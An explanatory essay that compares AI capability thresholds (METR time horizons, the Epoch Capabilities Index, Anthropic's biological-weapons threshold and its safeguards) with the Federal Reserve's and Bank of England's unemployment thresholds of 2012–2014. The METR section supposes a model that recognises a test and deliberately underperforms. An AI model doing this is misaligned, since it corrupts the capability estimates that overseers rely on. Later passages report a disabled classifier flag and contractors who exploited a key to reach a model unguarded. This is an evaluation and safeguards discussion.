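Weak elicitation lowers capability estimates. METR tests each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and relays its actions. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set and fixes obvious problems before running the full suite, but the choice of scaffold still affects the result.

METR's estimates changed when it moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same version 1.0 tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, a drop of 17%. GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both models had significantly higher task scores under Vivaria, so anyone who had used only Inspect would have underrated them. The gap for o3 did not persist on the enlarged task suite, where its horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

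Faults in the tests can have a similar effect. In a forum thread started by tdko, one participant notes that GPT-5's first horizon of 137 minutes could have been 161 minutes without failures caused by something other than the model's ability.

These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals, but they are a different kind of error. Chance in which tasks are included can push an estimate up or down, and adding tasks reduces that error. A poor scaffold lowers measured ability on every task, so adding tasks does not remove the bias, and the intervals do not account for it. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would cause the same kind of error, and a better scaffold would not necessarily fix it.

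### A steadier trend than its levels

Since the levels are so uncertain, a developer might prefer to rely on the growth rate, and there is decent support for doing so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Not every correction lowers the figures, since counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and affect the doubling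 time.

The length of a measured time horizon also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer about two hours, and perhaps take an experienced employee much less.

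A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling is an equal step in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for an AI, and compared these estimates with the human times. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to say what a given rise in the horizon means for dangers that aren't measured in hours.

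METR published a harder set of tests on November 20, 2026, including tasks estimated to take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, report that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish (their time horizon) is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the measured horizon puts a warning about four months too early or too late.

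The update also includes open-ended work that a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Estimates of how close AI is to automating AI research would be very different if based on these tasks rather than the week-long coding tasks, and it isn't obvious how much weight each kind should have.

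### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Anthropic has an internal version. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The method estimates every model's ability and every test item's difficulty together from the results. A model's expected result on an item depends on how far its ability exceeds the item's difficulty. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can continue when one benchmark saturates. However, its points have no everyday meaning, whereas anyone can picture a four-hour task.

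Estimating everything together also means that a new benchmark can change old scores. Suppose two models score 95% and 96% on an old benchmark. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, the gap between them is 0.23. Researchers then add a harder benchmark on which the models score 20% and 60%, a gap of 1.79. The best joint estimate of the gap lies between these two values, so at least one model's ability score has to move, even though neither model has changed and nobody has repeated the old test. If new benchmarks mainly widen the gaps between the strongest models, the recent trend also becomes steeper, much as it did in METR's version 1.1. A company that set a threshold in index points would need to state which version of the index it meant, or keep the set of benchmarks fixed and accept that it would eventually saturate.

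Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, its newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. At about 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes a little over four months.

The evidence mostly suggests that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The report came out in April 2026, about a year and a half after OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview.

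A high score on Epoch AI's index does not establish what a model can do in a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

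## Published unemployment thresholds, 2012 to 2014

Unemployment is much easier to measure than the output gap or the abilities of an AI model. The figures come out within weeks, and statisticians barely revise them. The Federal Reserve in 2012 and the Bank of England in 2013 each tied its interest rate to a published unemployment threshold. Both banks announced new guidance before unemployment reached the threshold.

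The central banks had cut their short-term rates almost to zero after the 2008 financial crisis and had little room to cut further. They could still lower longer-term rates by persuading people that short-term rates would stay low, which economists call forward guidance. The interest rate on a three-year loan is roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over those years. If they expect 0.25%, 0.25% and 2%, the loan's rate is about 0.8%. If the central bank convinces them that the short-term rate will also be 0.25% in the third year, the loan's rate falls to 0.25%.

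### Thresholds and triggers

The Federal Reserve at first gave dates for how long it expected to keep interest rates near zero, and by September 2012 the date was at least mid-2015. On December 12 it replaced the date with economic conditions. The Federal Reserve (2012) said it "currently anticipates" keeping the federal funds rate between 0 and 0.25% "at least as long as the unemployment rate remains above 6-1/2 percent". Its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead also had to stay at or below 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations had to remain "well anchored", meaning that people still expected inflation to return to about 2%. It would also consider other information, including further labour-market measures and financial developments, which left it free to change course for almost any reason. Even so, Appelbaum (2012), in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target*, noted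 that the bank had never before published such a specific economic objective.

The Bank of England followed on August 7, 2013, when its Monetary Policy Committee said in the *Inflation Report* (2013) that it intended not to raise the Bank's main interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment "has fallen to a threshold of 7%". Any of three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance: a forecast that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher; a loss of confidence among the public or investors that inflation would stay near the 2% target; or a judgment by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not otherwise contain.

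A trigger obliges a central bank to act when the economy reaches it, while a threshold only ends the bank's promise not to act. In the March 2013 *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, calls the conditions "thresholds, not triggers". According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012), a few officials worried that the public would mistake the threshold for a trigger or for the committee's long-run goal.

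An AI developer's capability threshold is closer to a trigger, because the developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches it. The central banks had instead promised not to take a protective step, raising rates, until unemployment fell far enough. The difference mattered because unemployment approached both banks' thresholds while inflation was falling, and a trigger would have forced them to raise rates in response to what now looks like a false alarm.

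### Forecasts and outcomes

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Unemployment at the announcement | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Estimated natural rate at the announcement | 5.2–6.0% | about 6.5% |
| When officials expected to reach the threshold | around the end of 2015 | as likely after the third quarter of 2016 as before |
| New guidance without the number | March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7% | February 2014, with unemployment at 7.1% |
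| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |

In December 2012, most Federal Reserve officials expected unemployment to be between 6.8% and 7.3% at the end of 2014, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2013). Unemployment was already below that range in early 2014. The forecast was not unusually bad, since the same document gives 1.5 percentage points as the typical error for unemployment forecasts that far ahead. Officials expected unemployment to fall by about half a point a year, so an ordinary error could change when it reached the threshold by about three years.

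The surprise came sooner in Britain. After the announcement, City A.M. ran the headline *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, with an article that put the number of extra jobs needed to reach the threshold at about 750,000. Almost half a million more people found work in the next six months. Unemployment was 7.1% in the three months to November 2013, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true figure might already have been below 7%.

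The Federal Reserve changed its guidance in two steps. In December 2013, Chairman Bernanke said that rates would probably stay near zero "well past the time" that unemployment fell below 6.5% (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, 2013). In March 2014, the committee dropped the 6.5% threshold and said that its policy intentions had not changed (Federal Reserve, 2014).

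Officials' intentions seem to have been fairly stable. In December 2012, 14 of the 19 thought the first rate rise should come in 2015 or later. It came in December 2015, so they were roughly right about the date, though they were wrong about unemployment. The committee had switched from a date to a condition so that its guidance would adapt to economic news, but the old date of mid-2015 was a better guide to what it did. This was partly luck, because unemployment fell faster than officials expected but their estimates of the natural rate fell too, and the two surprises partly cancelled out.

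### Why unemployment was a poor guide

The Bank of England's policymakers chose unemployment for their threshold because the figure appears after about six weeks, rarely changes much and makes sense to the public (*Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance*, 2013). They set the threshold half a percentage point above their staff's estimate of the natural rate, since they would need to begin raising interest rates before unemployment got that low. The threshold therefore had a safety margin and relied on an accurate, timely measurement. Its weakness was that it assumed a given fall in unemployment would use up a predictable amount of the economy's slack.

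This assumption failed partly because productivity growth was weak. Suppose that output grows by 2.5% in a country with 30 million people in work. Employers need about 150,000 extra workers if each worker produces 2% more, but 750,000 if productivity is flat, so unemployment falls much faster when productivity is flat. The Bank had illustrated the path of unemployment with productivity growth of between 1.5% and 2.25% a year. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) for February explained that productivity hardly recovered in 2013.

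The unemployment rate can also fall without anyone finding a job, because it counts only people who are looking for one. The Bank warned about this in August 2013. By its figures, Britain had about 32 million people working or looking for work. If 280,000 of the unemployed had stopped looking, the rate would have dropped from 7.8% to 7% with no new jobs. Britain's fall came mainly from hiring, but in the United States a shrinking labour force accounted for part of the decline in November 2012, just before the Federal Reserve announced its threshold.

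The rapid fall in unemployment was only partly misleading. The Bank took weak productivity to mean that firms had less spare capacity than it had thought. But pay was growing slowly, many people wanted longer hours, and long-term unemployment was falling unusually fast, so the Bank's staff lowered their estimate of the natural rate from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%. Inflation had dropped from 2.9% in June to 2% in December. None of the knockouts had been triggered, and the Bank put the chance of inflation reaching 2.5% at about a third.

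The knockouts might not have helped much if the error had gone the other way and the committee had overestimated slack. The Bank bases its inflation forecast partly on its estimate of slack, so the forecast would also have tended to be too low and would have given no warning that the threshold was wrong. The Bank recognised this in August 2013 and added the knockout on inflation expectations partly because that knockout drew on outside surveys and market prices.

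In its new guidance of February 2014, the Bank promised to use up the remaining spare capacity, which it estimated at 1% to 1.5% of output, over two to three years and to raise rates only gradually after that. The Bank could measure the unemployment rate, which it had used before, to within a few tenths of a point. Its estimate of spare capacity was smaller than the typical revisions that Orphanides and van Norden had found in American data. The new guidance was closer to what the Bank cared about, but outsiders could no longer check whether the economy had met the condition.

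### What the guidance achieved

The change drew a mixed response. In *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking*, the economist George Buckley described it as dropping a conditional commitment and returning to the traditional practice of weighing all the news as it comes in, which he called guidance "in the true sense of the word". Analysts quoted in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) called the new policy confusing.

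Even so, people seem to have understood the original promise quite well. In a Reuters poll in late January 2014, economists expected unemployment to reach 7% about 18 months earlier than they had before, but the first rate rise only six months earlier. If they had thought 7% was a trigger, the two dates should have moved together. Financial markets hardly reacted when unemployment fell to 6.9% in the three months to February and the August guidance lapsed, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* for May 2014.

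Companies noticed the guidance more than households did. The Bank's regional agents surveyed 1,574 companies. About 90% could pick the guidance out from a list, and 47% expected low rates to last longer because of it. Among households, only about a fifth could identify the guidance, and 23% expected low rates for longer. More companies said it had led them to bring forward investment or hire staff than said the opposite. The results suggest that the guidance had some effect, although taking part was voluntary and companies' own accounts of why they invest are imperfect evidence.

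Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the Federal Reserve's decision to drop its 6.5% unemployment threshold in March 2014. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on dissenting vote at March 19 2014 meeting* (2014), he said that the guidance had been "highly effective at shaping market expectations" and proposed a new threshold of 5.5%. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke as chair, agreed that the guidance had been useful. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014), she explained that while unemployment was above 6.5%, the committee knew that the economy was not close to full employment. As unemployment fell, the committee had to look at many more indicators to judge how close it was.

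Yellen's explanation is the best defence of the thresholds. A rough proxy can show that an economy is far from its limit, much as a simple biology quiz can show that a weak AI model is far from dangerous. Near the limit, the proxy is too rough to show whether the economy has reached it, and policymakers have to decide what to do without relying on it. Neither bank had explained in advance how it would make that decision.

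### The falling natural rate

The Federal Reserve's estimates of the natural rate of unemployment rose after the financial crisis and then fell for most of the decade. In January 2012 most officials put the longer-run unemployment rate between 5.2% and 6.0%, which the committee described as substantially higher than several years earlier, in a statement quoted by ForexLive. The range was the same in December 2012. In March 2014 a reporter at Yellen's press conference put the average estimate at 5.4%. The median estimate was 4.1% by the end of 2019 and unchanged in the June 2020 projections, according to MNI's *Insta Review Federal Reserve* (2020). Judged by that later estimate, 6.5% unemployment was more than two points above the natural rate.

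Jerome Powell, who became chair in 2018, discussed these changes in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), a speech at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Economists write the natural rate of unemployment as u* and the equilibrium real interest rate as r*, and under conventional theory policymakers should steer by these "stars". Powell pointed out that many estimates of both had fallen by about a percentage point while the committee was withdrawing its support for the economy. The following month, John Williams, president of the New York Fed and a pioneer in estimating r*, said that what had looked like a bright point of light had become "a fuzzy blur", as the Richmond Fed reported.

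The Taylor rule shows how much such errors matter. Suppose unemployment is 4.5% and inflation is on target at 2%. By a common rule of thumb, each point of unemployment below the natural rate corresponds to an output gap of about 2%. If the natural rate is 5.5% and r* is 2%, the output gap is +2% and the rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 2 + 0 + 1, or 5%. If the natural rate is really 4.5% and r* is 1%, the gap is zero and the rule gives 3%, so a committee using the old estimates would set rates 2 points too high.

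Economists lowered the estimates because unemployment kept falling and inflation did not rise. Nobody could have corrected the estimates much sooner, because economists learned how low unemployment could go before inflation rose only by letting the economy approach that limit. Learning this way is reasonable when a small overshoot does little damage.

Powell's main example was the late 1990s. In mid-1996 unemployment was below officials' estimate of the natural rate, and many on the committee wanted to raise interest rates before inflation picked up. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that productivity was growing faster and kept persuading them to wait one more meeting for clearer signs of inflation. The committee raised rates only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and inflation fell. Later estimates suggest that the economy still had slack in 1996 and early 1997. Officials had made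 the opposite error in the 1970s, and Powell concluded from both periods that policymakers should not rely heavily on any single real-time estimate.

Powell did not recommend waiting in every case. Policymakers who are unsure how strong their tools are should usually act cautiously, a principle he credited to the economist William Brainard. He made exceptions for severe events such as a financial crisis and for a loss of confidence that inflation will stay low, because doing too little can then do more harm than doing too much. He also warned that inflation might no longer be the best sign of excess, because the trouble before the previous two recessions had appeared mainly in financial markets. An AI developer worried about a catastrophe is probably closer to Powell's exceptions than to Greenspan's position in 1996.

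### Were the rate rises premature?

Powell gave the speech while the committee was raising interest rates. Schneider and Saphir (2018) reported in *Fed's Powell defends policy of gradual interest rate hikes* that the committee had raised rates twice that year and that investors expected two more rises before the year ended, despite criticism from President Trump. If the natural rate of unemployment was lower than the committee had believed, some of the rises since December 2015 may have been responses to a false alarm.

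The evidence for this view is fairly strong. Inflation was below 2% for most of the six years before 2018 and only reached the target that year. According to an October speech published by the Federal Reserve (2020), unemployment was at a 50-year low just before the pandemic and inflation was still slightly below 2%. The gains from growth had also begun to reach more people. An economy close to overheating should have had higher inflation. The lower estimates of r* also mean that each rate rise brought policy closer to restraining the economy than the committee thought at the time.

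By Powell's figures, one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.6 million jobs. If raising interest rates too early kept unemployment half a point higher than necessary for two years, about 800,000 more people were out of work during that time because of a mistaken estimate. Nobody can identify those people, so this kind of error is easy to underrate.

But the rises did not end the expansion. It became the longest on record, and unemployment had been near half-century lows since early 2018, as Powell (2019) noted in *Challenges for Monetary Policy*. A year earlier, Powell had argued that the gradual rises were part of why the economy was growing without overheating. This is possible, since monetary policy works with a delay and inflation might have risen later if rates had stayed at zero. But continued growth can't show that the rises were needed, because unemployment might have fallen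 just as far, and sooner, without them.

On balance, the rate rises look somewhat early, but they probably did only modest damage because the committee moved in small, reversible steps. It began cutting rates in July 2019, partly because of trade disputes and weak growth abroad. The falling estimates also influenced the Federal Reserve's (2020) new policy framework.

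## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

Anthropic's best-known threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. No number shows when a model has reached it, whereas the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could tell when unemployment had reached their thresholds, even though the figure meant less than they had hoped. Anthropic has had a threshold of this kind since its first policy in September 2023, and it introduced the matching safeguards in May 2025. By August 2026 it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold, but no test had settled whether they had.

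### Test intervals and the compute buffer

The 2023 policy relied on regular tests and a buffer. Both were tied to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. It would also test every three months, because extra training, better prompts and new tools can make an existing model more capable.

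The buffer was sixfold, so the tests had to be sensitive enough to produce a warning sign if a model with up to six times the tested model's effective compute might be dangerous. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute shows no warning sign and the buffer is reliable, no model below 600 units should be past the threshold. The next test is due at 400 units. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's illustration, it takes about seven and a half months to go from 100 to 400 units and just over two months to go from 400 to 600. In the worst case, Anthropic would have about two months between the first warning sign and a dangerous model.

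This works only if someone can predict, from tests on one model, what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not do this with confidence and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation. The second version of the policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results. It also dropped a rule that set the computing power for elicitation at 1%.

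The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late, and said that the extra time had produced better elicitation. It had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. If an improvement to an existing model makes it dangerous at a random point between tests, the average detection lag rises from six weeks to three months. That may still be a good trade, since detection takes much longer if a quarterly test misses the ability than if a careful twice-yearly test catches it.

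Another change in October 2024 mattered more for later events. Under the first policy, Anthropic specified tests in advance, and a model's results determined whether it needed stronger safeguards. The second policy instead required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, even if only because it was unsure of the model's abilities, the stronger safeguards applied.

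### The May 2025 activation

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models before May 2025 had ASL-2 protections. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that one of the next models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then began putting ASL-3 protections in place, before any model required them.

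Anthropic tested its next large model, Claude Opus 4, with question sets on virology and laboratory work, had experts probe it, and ran a small controlled trial. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score. The margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points. The trial tested only written plans, so it could not show whether anyone could have carried them out.

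Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a provisional measure and reserved the right to relax them if further study showed they were unnecessary. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4 and the need for higher ASL-4 protections for Opus 4.

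The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that scan a user's messages and Claude's replies as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, techniques that repeatedly get past a model's refusals and so let a user work through a long project, and did not try to stop every leak of a single, commonly available fact. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and searched stored conversations for signs of misuse.

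More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, stealing them would take a long time, and unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, so the response lag was at least seven months. Under the original scheme, Anthropic might have had as little as two months between a warning sign and a dangerous model. If it had waited for a definite result before starting work, it would have had to hold Opus 4 back for months or release it without the protections its policy required.

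Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. On May 14, 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but because Anthropic first applied the standard that same month, it will have trouble persuading outsiders that the timing was innocent.

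The provisional status also confused some readers. In a discussion of the EA Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The safeguards were the same, so there was no difference for users. But Anthropic had not said how dangerous the model was, so it had little evidence of danger to show a government or a competitor.

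### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still could not say whether its models were past the threshold, and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, since answering questions about biology is much easier than doing the work. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

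Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), published the same month, illustrates the difficulty. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks that together stood in for a longer, more dangerous process. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran the trial from June to August 2025 with the models then available.

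Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. However, the AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

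Only nine people completed the core set, so the main comparison is weak evidence about moderate effects. A trial of this size would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. It is better evidence against a dramatic effect, because far more than four of 77 people would have finished if mid-2025 models could reliably have guided a beginner through the work.

These results are reassuring about Opus 4 and its contemporaries, and they suggest that the May 2025 activation may have been a false alarm. They are much weaker evidence about the models on sale when the results came out. METR estimated a time horizon on software tasks of about two hours for o3, a leading model of spring 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Nobody knows how closely models' ability to help with laboratory work follows their software ability, but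 after a sixfold increase in the software time horizon, it is unsafe to assume that laboratory help did not improve.

The study may also have tested the wrong people. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, as a barrier. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemical work needed to build a bomb on his own. Hong and colleagues measured how AI affects typical beginners, who volunteered for part of a summer. The danger comes mostly from a few unusually determined beginners with years to spend, and no ethical trial can recruit them.

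In its first *Risk Report*, in February 2026, Anthropic combined this sort of evidence into an overall judgment, rating the danger from known kinds of weapons as "very low but not negligible" after taking the safeguards into account. In the following months, the company moved closer to accepting that its models had the ability. A summary by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models* of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes the threshold for known weapons as likely crossed. By August, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed this threshold but not the one for novel weapons.

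### A new wording for novel weapons

The higher threshold covers weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic's concern here is groups with money and trained staff, who might already be able to make known weapons without AI. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded this threshold, saying the new text would better match the threat it was concerned about.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the main change to the threshold, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Under the policy, the model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The policy compares this with a world that has only the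 AI models of 2023, so a model does not seem safer merely because its rivals are also capable.

The change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, because a model can help an expert team significantly, for example by halving the time it needs, without replacing any specialist. It may also have made the threshold easier to reach, because the current policy covers weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, while the February Risk Report described the danger as damage far beyond that of the pandemic.

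The stricter test of ability was the change that affected the result. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift (extra ability compared with working without the model), but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

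Critics have good reason to be suspicious of this change. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to the same harm. He expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous even if it has crossed no threshold. Central banks have also replaced thresholds they were about to reach, though the Federal Reserve said its intentions had not changed.

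The new wording has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine, and by 2026 AI was speeding up nearly all intellectual work. If every strong model crosses a threshold, a developer can't use it to decide which ones need special treatment. The rewording also seems to have changed the official verdict more than the safeguards. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections like those of ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and thezvi describes the classifiers on Mythos 5 as already covering almost everything biological. However, The Next Web notes that the company loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

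The Risk Report also estimated the probability of a disaster from novel weapons. According to thezvi, it gives each group that might try a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful group a 5% to 20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The overall range thezvi quotes is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

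The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and most of the difference comes from guesses about attempts and successes. thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. Even a 1 in 50 chance per decade is a serious risk for a catastrophe on this scale, though the report labels the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

Some of the people who worry Anthropic are trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Trials on beginners cannot measure how much a model helps trained scientists.

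### The eleven-month classifier gap

The August 2026 report also disclosed that one of the May 2025 safeguards, the classifiers that block dangerous biology, did not run on any conversations with Anthropic's outside contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

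The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so reviewers had no sign of the failure. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the low-resource attackers that the lower threshold concerns. Anthropic now believes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

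When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

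Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a weapons project would need sustained help over weeks. This is probably right, but the search had a weakness. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company wants to keep customer data for longer because a weapons project can consist of requests that look harmless one by one. A contractor's short conversations could also look harmless individually and still form such a project, and the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges. thezvi also doubts that a project would need sustained help, because a group stuck on one specific problem might need only one good answer.

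The February Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms. Because of the discovery, Anthropic decided in August that the risk in February had been "low" rather than "very low". This resembles a correction to a past estimate of the output gap, except that the error was about the safeguards. The output gap and METR's time horizons are estimates of how close the threshold is. Anthropic thought it had responded in May 2025, but for this traffic the response took effect eleven months later.

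In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It now thinks it more likely that other similar failures remain undetected.

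These failures weaken the case for waiting until a threshold is close before adding safeguards. A developer that introduces a safeguard early has time to find out where it doesn't work. Anthropic took eleven months to discover this fault, while its models were probably still of limited use to a novice. If it had introduced the classifiers only with Mythos Preview, the same fault could have left a much more capable model exposed for just as long.

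### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's main competitors made similar decisions within three months of the Opus 4 release. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

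Google DeepMind builds the precaution into its tests by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that an alert should come before a model reaches that level. In August 2025 it reported in a model card that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards while it investigated further. This approach has a practical advantage over Anthropic's, because the company can report an alert without saying that the model is dangerous. DeepMind still needs a reliable way to decide how far below the critical level to set the alert threshold, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed because of the same problem.

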